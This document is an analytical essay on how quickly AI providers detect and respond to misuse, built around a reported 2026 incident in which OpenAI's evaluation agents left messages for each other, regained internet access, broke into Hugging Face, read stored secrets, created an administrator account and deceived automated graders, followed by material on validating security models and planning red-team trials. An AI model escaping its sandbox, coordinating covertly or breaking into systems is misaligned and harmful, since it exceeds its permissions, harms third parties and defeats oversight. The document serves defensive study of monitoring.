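In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work without internet access. They left each other messages in an internal software store, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face's systems for solutions instead of solving the tasks as intended.

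In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a detailed timeline, with many events timed to the minute. The timeline includes several occasions when staff saw part of what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message, asking others for a missing file | |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | |
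| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and responders trace it to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The software store has failed, and responders find an unauthorised user and signs of an administrator-level break-in | They take it offline, rebuild it and fix the weakness; evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
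| 19 July | A security tool raises an alarm about unusual account activity | They begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contact Hugging Face and link the two incidents |

The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, about 76 hours later. OpenAI began stopping the runs about 282 hours after the agents regained access. It would have had to detect and respond almost four times as fast to prevent the intrusion. Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrator access to several computer clusters in less than 13 hours.

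The detection time depends on where the clock starts.

| Starting point | Time until the alarm of 19 July |
|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | 68 days |
| The internal team's sighting, about 26 May | 54 days |
| The first security alarm, 27 June | 22 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 11.5 days |
| First data from Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | 8 days |

The response time is just as uncertain, ranging from five and a half hours to ten days depending on what counts as containment. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July. Before then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another copy running and stopped it on 29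 July.

In another incident, for which fewer dates are available, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August, six to eleven weeks later. The government was told on 10 September, so it could not start its own response until at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

### Between a signal and its recognition

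In the Hugging Face incident, the first signal came two months before the intrusion. OpenAI had time to act, but nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood what the signals meant. A model with a single detection time does not show this delay, because it combines the time until a signal appears with the time until someone recognises it.

Suppose two providers each take ten days to detect misuse. The first waits nine days for a signal and takes one more to recognise it, while the second gets a signal after one day and takes nine more to recognise it. A monitor that halved the wait for a signal would cut the first provider's detection time to five and a half days, but the second's only to nine and a half. The second provider should instead improve how its staff handle signals.

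A simple model can include both delays. If signals about a case arrive at random, k days apart on average, and staff recognise each one with probability q, then:

average detection time = k/q

If a signal appears every ten days and each has a 25% chance of being recognised, detection takes 40 days on average. Doubling either the number of signals or the chance of recognition halves this to 20 days. But more signals usually also mean more false alarms and longer queues, which better recognition avoids.

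The formula treats each signal as an independent chance of detection, which is probably too optimistic. The 27 June alarm was easy to explain because the evaluation was meant to test hacking, and the same explanation would have fitted the next alarm. Ding also had a plausible explanation for his uploads. Once staff accept such an explanation, they may dismiss later signals more easily, in which case the formula would underestimate the detection time.

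Information about an incident also has to reach the people who decide how to respond. Responders had traced the alarm of 27 June to the message board, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The company had the information but restarted the evaluations a day later. Most of the models treat the defender as a single observer who either knows or doesn't.

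OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alarms, the system pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The pause rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when staff let the run continue after a genuine alarm. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop the run. The rule limits how long staff can hesitate, but not how long misuse can continue before the monitor detects it, because the 30 minutes start only at detection.

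OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then followed the new rule, they would have had ample time to stop the intrusion. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident in detail. A test on new incidents would be stronger evidence.

### Why these agents cannot stand in for human misusers

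The timeline is detailed partly because the incident started inside OpenAI's own research systems. Using it to model misuse by people would distort the estimates, because the two cases differ in several ways. Some of these differences would make the estimates too high and others too low.

The agents in the evaluation ran without the classifiers and automated reviews that OpenAI applies to its customers. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the activity. A customer who tried the same thing would therefore probably be flagged earlier, and the activity would be harder to explain innocently, since few customers have a reason to break into other companies.

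Human misuse would be harder to detect than the agents' behaviour, because a human misuser has more reason to hide. The agents stated openly in their reasoning when they were trying to deceive the automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A person, by contrast, can plan an attack away from the provider's systems and send only requests that look harmless.

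OpenAI could also respond by stopping its own evaluations and cutting off access to the model, whereas a provider that bans a customer has to keep the model running for everyone else. The agents' case also can't be used to estimate how often people attempt misuse, because the agents went looking for answers mostly when a task was too hard. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.

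An insider is a closer comparison. Like a security engineer, the agents had legitimate access and an assignment that made attacks look like normal work, so the engineer's employer could make the same mistake OpenAI's staff made on 27 June. But an engineer can also answer questions about an alarm, as Ding did, and may talk an investigator out of a correct suspicion.

Attack speed is probably the part of these timelines that applies best to misuse. The agents took 76 hours to get from internet access to the first stolen data, and they spent part of that time working out where to look. A person who directed equally capable agents at Hugging Face might have needed no more time than that, and perhaps much less.

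## Evidence needed to validate a model

OpenAI's agents took 76 hours to get from internet access to Hugging Face's data, and a modeller can use that figure as an attack time. But one incident isn't enough to establish whether the model's success rates are right. To find out, the modeller has to check whether the program works as intended, whether its inputs match reality, and whether its predictions come true.

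*The Modeling Process*, a set of course notes, quotes definitions of verification and validation from AIAA, an American aerospace institute. Verification is checking whether a program accurately represents its developer's description of the model. Validation is checking how accurately the model represents the real world, "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". A model can therefore be valid for one purpose but not for another.

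Earlier examples show what can go wrong with each. Programming Clymer and colleagues' risk formula as misprinted would be a verification error. McQueen and colleagues used one working day as the time for an easy attack, an input that nobody had checked. Sandia did compare predictions from its response-team simulation with real cases, but the predictions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in real times.

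Correct predictions don't prove that the inputs are right, because errors can cancel. Suppose attacks take 24 hours on average, detection takes 12 and the response takes 12, but a modeller's estimates are double the true values. The simple formula for defence success depends only on ratios, so it still gives the correct 40%. If the provider then cuts its response by six hours, the true rate rises to 52%, but the model predicts 46%.

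### CNA's partial validation

CNA, a research organisation that did this work for the US Navy, compared one prediction of its model of cyber combat with real intrusions. In the model, two or more sides break into each other's networks. One countdown timer represents the time an intruder needs to get in, and another the time to reach the target. While the intruder is inside, every defensive tool gets a chance to detect them at each time step. The chance that all the tools miss is:

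chance of escaping one check = (1 − p₁/w) × (1 − p₂/w) × … × (1 − pₙ/w)

Here p₁ to pₙ describe how good the tools are, and w describes how hard the intruder's software is to detect. A defender can remove an intruder it has detected, and the intruder must then start again with new software. Skilled intruders pause to reduce their risk before they move on. The program runs each scenario hundreds or thousands of times.

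An error in CNA's description of its timers shows why verification is worth doing. CNA draws the timers' lengths from a Poisson distribution and says that, for averages of ten or more, roughly half the draws fall within 5% of the average. For an average of 20 steps, only about a quarter do, and the share doesn't reach half until the average is about 180. Attack times in the program can therefore vary much more than the description suggests.

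If an intruder has the same chance of escaping every check, the model predicts that durations follow a geometric distribution, which falls steadily from the start. This is the discrete version of the memoryless distribution. CNA looked for this pattern in the VERIS Community Database, a voluntary collection of public incident records. Of 8,868 records, 1,301 gave the time from break-in to discovery in units of days or longer. CNA divided these into four groups and fitted a separate curve to each, because people tend to round to whole weeks, months or years. The groups in CNA's results add up to only 1,245 records.

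The table gives R², the share of the variation in the data that each curve reproduces. The last column converts CNA's results into a daily chance of detection.

| Unit in the record | Records | R² | Chance of escaping for one more unit | Chance of detection per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 203 | 0.95 | 75% | 25% |
| Weeks | 113 | 0.79 | 67% | 5.6% |
| Months | 663 | 0.83 | 77% | 0.9% |
| Years | 266 | 0.95 | 69% | 0.1% |

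Each curve fits its own group fairly well, but the daily chance of detection differs by a factor of about 250 between the groups. No single memoryless distribution could produce all four. At the rate for the "years" group, only about 1% of intrusions would end within two weeks, yet 16% of the records are in days. Different rates are plausible because intruders and defenders differ in skill. But CNA grouped the intrusions by how long they lasted, so a modeller predicting the length of a new intrusion doesn't know which group's rate to use.

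CNA also started each curve at the most common duration in its group, which is two weeks for intrusions recorded in weeks and two months for those recorded in months. This leaves out the rise before the peak, which the model doesn't predict. CNA attributes the peaks to people recording a one-week intrusion as seven days, a reasonable but untested explanation.

### Why one matching distribution is not enough

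Even a perfect match would validate only the detection times. Suppose a monitor checks once a day and detects 25% of the remaining intruders each time, as in CNA's "days" group. If attacks take one day and the response is instant, the defence stops 25% of them. If attacks take ten days, it stops 94%, or 76% if the response takes five days. The distribution of detection times is the same in all three cases, so a provider can't use the match to determine which success rate applies.

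CNA's comparison doesn't test the attack timers or response times, or whether attackers who work slowly are also harder to detect. It leaves out intrusions that nobody detected. CNA considers these of minimal consequence for its study of time to detection, but they matter a great deal for defence success because each is a potential failure. The comparison also leaves out durations of less than a day, which a provider would most want to know about if an agent can rob a freight company in eleven hours.

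The comparison also gives little support to CNA's best-known finding, that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at finding them. CNA considers an intruder who stays for two years on average while the defender checks on 220 workdays a year. The intruder has to escape an average of 440 checks, which requires a 99.77% chance of escaping each one. If the defender has five equally good tools, each can have only a 0.045% chance of detecting the intruder at each check. With 100 tools, that chance is 0.0023%.

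The arithmetic is right, but the size of the gap depends on how often the defender checks. With monthly checks, the same two-year stay requires each of the five tools to have a 0.8% chance of detecting the intruder per check, about 18 times higher. The comparison of skill is also odd. The formula treats an intruder and a tool as equally good when p/w is 1, meaning the tool is certain to detect the intruder at the first check. An intruder facing a tool with a 1% chance per check already counts as 100 times better than the defender. The finding is really that an intruder who faces hundreds of checks must have a very small chance of being caught at each.

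### Security measurement since 2009

CNA's partial validation is more than many models get. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel (2009) reviewed a significant part of the research from 1981 to 2008 that tried to quantify security, classifying it by what the researchers measured, what they assumed and how they validated their methods. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" and could not tell which results held for systems in use.

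A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objects that the hypothesis Verendel examined is too broad. It argues that nobody can represent "health" correctly with numbers, but doctors measure many useful aspects of it, and a measure can be useful without being fully correct. This reasonably supports measuring detection times, but a modeller who combines those measurements into a probability of defence success still needs to test the combination.

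Researchers have tested parts of the problem since then. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, examined a program that works out possible attack routes from a list of software flaws. A student thesis, *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, applied a Turing test, in which judges generally try to tell a program's answers from a person's, to a probabilistic model of attacks. Passing such a test shows that the model resembles an expert, so if experts misjudge how long attacks take, the model will too.

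Other work suggests that the gap remains. *Towards Approaches to Continuous Assessment of Cyber Risk* (2015) reports little documented evidence that the risk scores organisations use correlate with the risks they face. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, found that accurate inputs for cost models are hard to obtain and that researchers rarely check which inputs matter most. They also note that the usual accuracy measures for monitors don't account for how early an attack is detected. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) still concluded that policymakers can't describe empirically how secure the digital world is.

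Collecting more incident data won't be enough to validate a model. In *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, Woods and Böhme show how simple statistical relationships lead to spurious results. For example, the companies that attackers target most often may also buy the most monitoring, so a naive comparison could suggest that monitoring causes break-ins.

### A validation programme for an AI provider

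Unlike most of these researchers, an AI provider can deliberately misuse its own service and record what happens. It could use the results to directly test predictions about whether its defences will succeed.

Before each round of trials, the modellers should write down their forecasts and give them to someone who doesn't work on the model. They should forecast the chance of stopping each kind of attack and the detection and response times, and state which results would count against the model. Without this record, they can adjust the inputs after the trials until the model reproduces the results, and the model will seem to have predicted them.

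Testers use ordinary accounts to plant attacks on dummy companies. A few people outside the review team need to know which accounts these are, so that they can end a trial that gets out of hand or stop an invented crime from being reported to the police. They should also limit the number of trials, because planted cases take reviewers' time away from real ones.

Each trial should run from the first log entry to the ban. Separate tests of the monitor and the reviewers would miss failures between them, such as the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when the leaders of the incident response did not understand what responders had found. Before each trial, the testers should define the point after which the harm can no longer be prevented, for example when the last of the dummy company's records has left its network.

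A planted trial can also measure the attack time, which nobody observes when a provider stops a real attack. After the ban, the testers can continue on an isolated copy of the dummy network and record when they finish.

Planted cases of misuse must not be easier to recognise than real ones. Iannacone and Bridges describe a dataset that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced in 1998 to test intrusion monitors. It contained hundreds of attacks in the traffic of thousands of simulated machines. Critics found traces of the simulation that could distort the results, and noted that a large share of the attacks were conspicuous but low-impact. An AI provider would also make its planted cases easier to recognise if it ran its trials from new accounts with no history.

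Insider trials need their own forecasts and results. Suppose a provider stops 285 of 300 external attacks but only four of 20 by insiders. It stops 90% of attacks overall, even though insiders succeed four times in five. The tester in an insider trial should do a real job for weeks before the attack and continue doing it during the attack. Where a business customer handles the flags itself, the trial has to take place there, with the agreement of a senior manager who is not on the security team.

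#### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard way to score forecasts of events that either happen or don't:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability that the provider stops an attack and the outcome, which is 1 if the provider stops it and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the provider stops the attack and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

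Suppose a provider faces 100 fast attacks and 100 slow ones, and stops 20 of the fast and 90 of the slow. The table compares three models.

| Model | Forecast for fast attacks | Forecast for slow attacks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all attacks | 55% | 55% | 0.248 |
| Separate rates | 20% | 90% | 0.125 |
| Overconfident | 0% | 100% | 0.150 |

The model with a single rate predicts the total of 110 successes exactly, but it scores barely better than always predicting 50%. Its predictions would mislead the provider as soon as fast attacks became more common. The overconfident model distinguishes the two kinds of attack, but its overconfidence worsens its score.

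Modellers can check forecasts of detection and response times by giving a range for each and comparing it with the observed times. If they forecast that 80% of detection times will fall between one and 30 hours, about 80% of the observed times should fall in that range. When a case is still undetected at the end of the trial, they count its detection time as longer than the trial.

#### Repeating the trials

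The provider should repeat the trials when it changes its AI model or its monitors. A more capable model can shorten attacks, and a new monitor can change detection times and the number of false alarms reviewers must check. If testers plant five cases a week, even 59 trials take almost 12 weeks, and the provider may well have changed the model or a monitor by then.

A practical compromise is to run a full round of test attacks for each new AI model and a small fixed set after each monitor update, to reveal large changes quickly. Older results remain useful for measuring anything the update did not change, such as how long a reviewer takes to close an account once she is sure of misuse, but they can no longer be used to estimate the overall success rate.

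### How many trials a provider needs

Suppose the provider wants to show that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed. If 5% did succeed, the chance of stopping every attack in n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.85% for 59 trials. A provider that stops all 59 attacks can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% succeed. To claim that fewer than 1% succeed, it must stop every attack in 299 trials, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%.

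A single failure doesn't make the claim impossible, but the provider then needs more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 5% | Trials to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The provider has to choose a row before testing starts. Allowing no failures keeps the programme short, but a provider that meets the claim may well fail the test. A provider with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the maximum the claim allows, would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials.

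A provider must also report every round of testing. A provider with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test in a single round. If it runs ten rounds without improving anything, it has a 39% chance of passing at least one, and could publish only a round it passed.

These numbers apply separately to external misusers and insiders, so supporting a failure rate below 5% for both takes at least 118 trials, 59 for each group. A company that can arrange only two insider trials a month might need years to complete them.

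### One red team and many misusers

The calculation assumes independent trials, but 59 attempts by one red team are not independent. The testers share training, tools and favourite methods, so if the monitor detects their first attack, it will probably detect the next.

In an extreme case, suppose 10% of methods always defeat the monitor and the other 90% never do. A red team that uses one randomly chosen method for all 59 trials has a 90% chance of recording no failures. If it records none, the provider would claim a failure rate below 5% when the true rate is 10%. If 59 teams each chose a method independently, the chance of no failures would be 0.2%.

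Trials that are only partly similar also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose ten teams run 30 trials each, and results within a team have a correlation of 0.2. A standard formula divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8. The 300 trials then provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, which is too few to show even that the failure rate is below 5%.

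The choice of attacker can greatly affect the result of a security test. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack programs in a cyber range for 1,700 hours in total. One program, Lore, compromised 97% of the machines on average. Caldera compromised 7%, and Infection Monkey none. A test using only Infection Monkey, however long, would have made the network seem safe from automated attack.

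Using several teams of testers with different backgrounds would help, as would spreading the trials over many weeks so that a temporary fault or a busy spell doesn't affect them all. Neither solves the problem that real misusers adapt. They learn which requests lead to bans, share what works and have strong reasons to keep trying, whereas testers stop when their contracts end. A monitor's developers also tend to know the attacks in their own tests.

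Iannacone and Bridges describe a competition dataset, based on DARPA's, in which the test attacks in two categories differed so much from the training attacks that, according to a later study, no machine-learning method could learn to detect them. When the researchers merged the training and test sets and divided them again, the same methods did far better. A monitor's results against attacks like those it has already seen may therefore be of little use for predicting how well it will detect new kinds of attack.

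A provider can measure how well it stops misusers who adapt by telling some testers why earlier attempts failed and letting them try again. Suppose it stops 98% of first attempts but only 60% of attempts by testers who have learned from their failures. If one misuser in ten adapts, it stops 94% of attempts overall, and if half do, it stops 79%. The provider cannot learn from trials what share of misusers will adapt next year, so it should publish the two rates separately.

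### Fast flags and slow recognition

How quickly defenders notice an attack differs between experiments and incident records. In experiments, monitors flag misuse within a few dozen turns, which a fast agent completes in minutes. Defenders took days, months or years in the recorded incidents.

| Evidence | Result | When the clock stops | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' linking monitor | 25.4 turns | Automated flag | Human review; elapsed time |
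| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11.5 days from renewed internet access | Alarm that led staff to stop the runs | The safeguards that apply to customers |
| Mandiant's investigations | Median of 14 days | Detection by anyone | Undetected intrusions; cases solved without consultants |
| CNA's database records | More than half recorded in months | Discovery | Undetected intrusions; durations under a day |
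| ACFE's fraud cases | Median of 12 months | Detection by anyone | Undetected frauds; examiners' smaller cases |

These results can all be correct, partly because they describe different cases. Suppose a provider faces 1,000 attacks, and its monitor flags 950 within minutes, in time to prevent any harm. People recognise the other 50 after about 40 days, and only those 50 enter an incident database. The typical detection time would be minutes in a test of the monitor and about 40 days in the database. A modeller who applied the 40-day figure to all attacks would badly underestimate the defence, and one who applied the monitor's figure to all of them would miss every case that caused harm.

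Detection times are also measured to different endpoints. An automated flag is sometimes only a first signal, and recognition can come much later. Selection can't explain the 22 days between OpenAI's first security alarm and the one that led it to stop the runs, or the 19 months Google took to recognise Linwei Ding's theft.

Some defenders did not use the monitors that do well in experiments. OpenAI's evaluation and Anthropic's contractor traffic ran without the usual classifiers, and most of the companies in the intrusion and fraud records had no AI system that logged every step. For these cases, the experiments may show what a defence could achieve, while the records may show what defences were in place.

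Planted trials could show how much each explanation contributes if the provider records when the attack is first flagged, when a person first looks at the flag, when the misuse is recognised and when it is contained. For example, if flags came within minutes but recognition took two weeks, that would suggest the delay was in handling alarms. If flags came within minutes in the trials but took weeks in real cases at the same provider, the planted attacks were probably too easy, or the monitor was not covering all the traffic. Until someone publishes such trials, it seems safest to use experimental times for the automated flag and incident records for slow human recognition, without treating either as the detection time for all misuse.

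### Decisions that can tolerate an unvalidated model

A provider has to make some decisions before its trials are complete. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) notes that validation is fairly straightforward when a model has settled theory and reliable data behind it, but that planners often face models or data of "massively uncertain" validity. A provider using such a model needs to know whether its decision depends on the parts that may be wrong.

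Comparing two response plans can be safe. Suppose detection and response each take 12 hours on average, and the provider has the resources to halve only one of them. The table uses the simple formula, assuming memoryless detection and response times and no missed cases.

| Average attack time | Success if the response time is halved | Success if the detection time is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 hours | 8% | 4% |
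| 12 hours | 30% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 71% | 69% |

The faster response is better in all three rows, even though the success rate varies ninefold between them and nobody may know which row is right. In this formula, it is better for any attack time if detection and response initially take equally long. The comparison can still mislead if an error affects the plans differently. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of attacks, and the money spent on detection would also reduce that to 10%. Better detection would then stop 62% of 48-hour attacks, and the faster response only 56%.

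*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) describes other legitimate uses, mostly with examples from military planning. One is to argue from a favourable case. A combat simulation in which new weapons always work as advertised makes them look better than a real battle would. If a weapon does badly even in the simulation, planners have a reason to reject it, but a good result is no reason to buy it. A provider could likewise assume that every flag is correct and that a reviewer is always free. If its response plan still fails to stop a one-hour theft, the plan will fail in practice too. If the plan succeeds under those assumptions, that is little evidence that it will work in practice.

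An unvalidated model can also be used as part of a system if the system's results are tested independently of the model. Hodges describes a US Air Force program that scheduled repairs using a model of part failures, even though decades of data contradicted the model. Early results suggested that the schedules worked anyway. Similarly, a provider could use a doubtful model to decide which alerts reviewers open first, as long as it checks whether they find more misuse that way. Hodges warns against testing such a system inside its own model, because the simulated world satisfies all the system's assumptions and so provides the easiest possible test.

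Decisions that depend on the attack success rate itself need a validated model. Examples include releasing a dangerous AI model because fewer than 1% of attacks are predicted to succeed, promising to keep risk below a fixed threshold, as the hypothetical developer does, and replacing night-shift reviewers with an automated system because a simulation predicts no loss of safety. Mistakes in these decisions may be irreversible, and an error of a few percentage points can change which option is right. The provider would need trials of the actual system against attackers it didn't choose for convenience, covering misuse by staff as well as customers. Without such trials, it should base the decision on safeguards whose effect it has measured, or limit who gets access.
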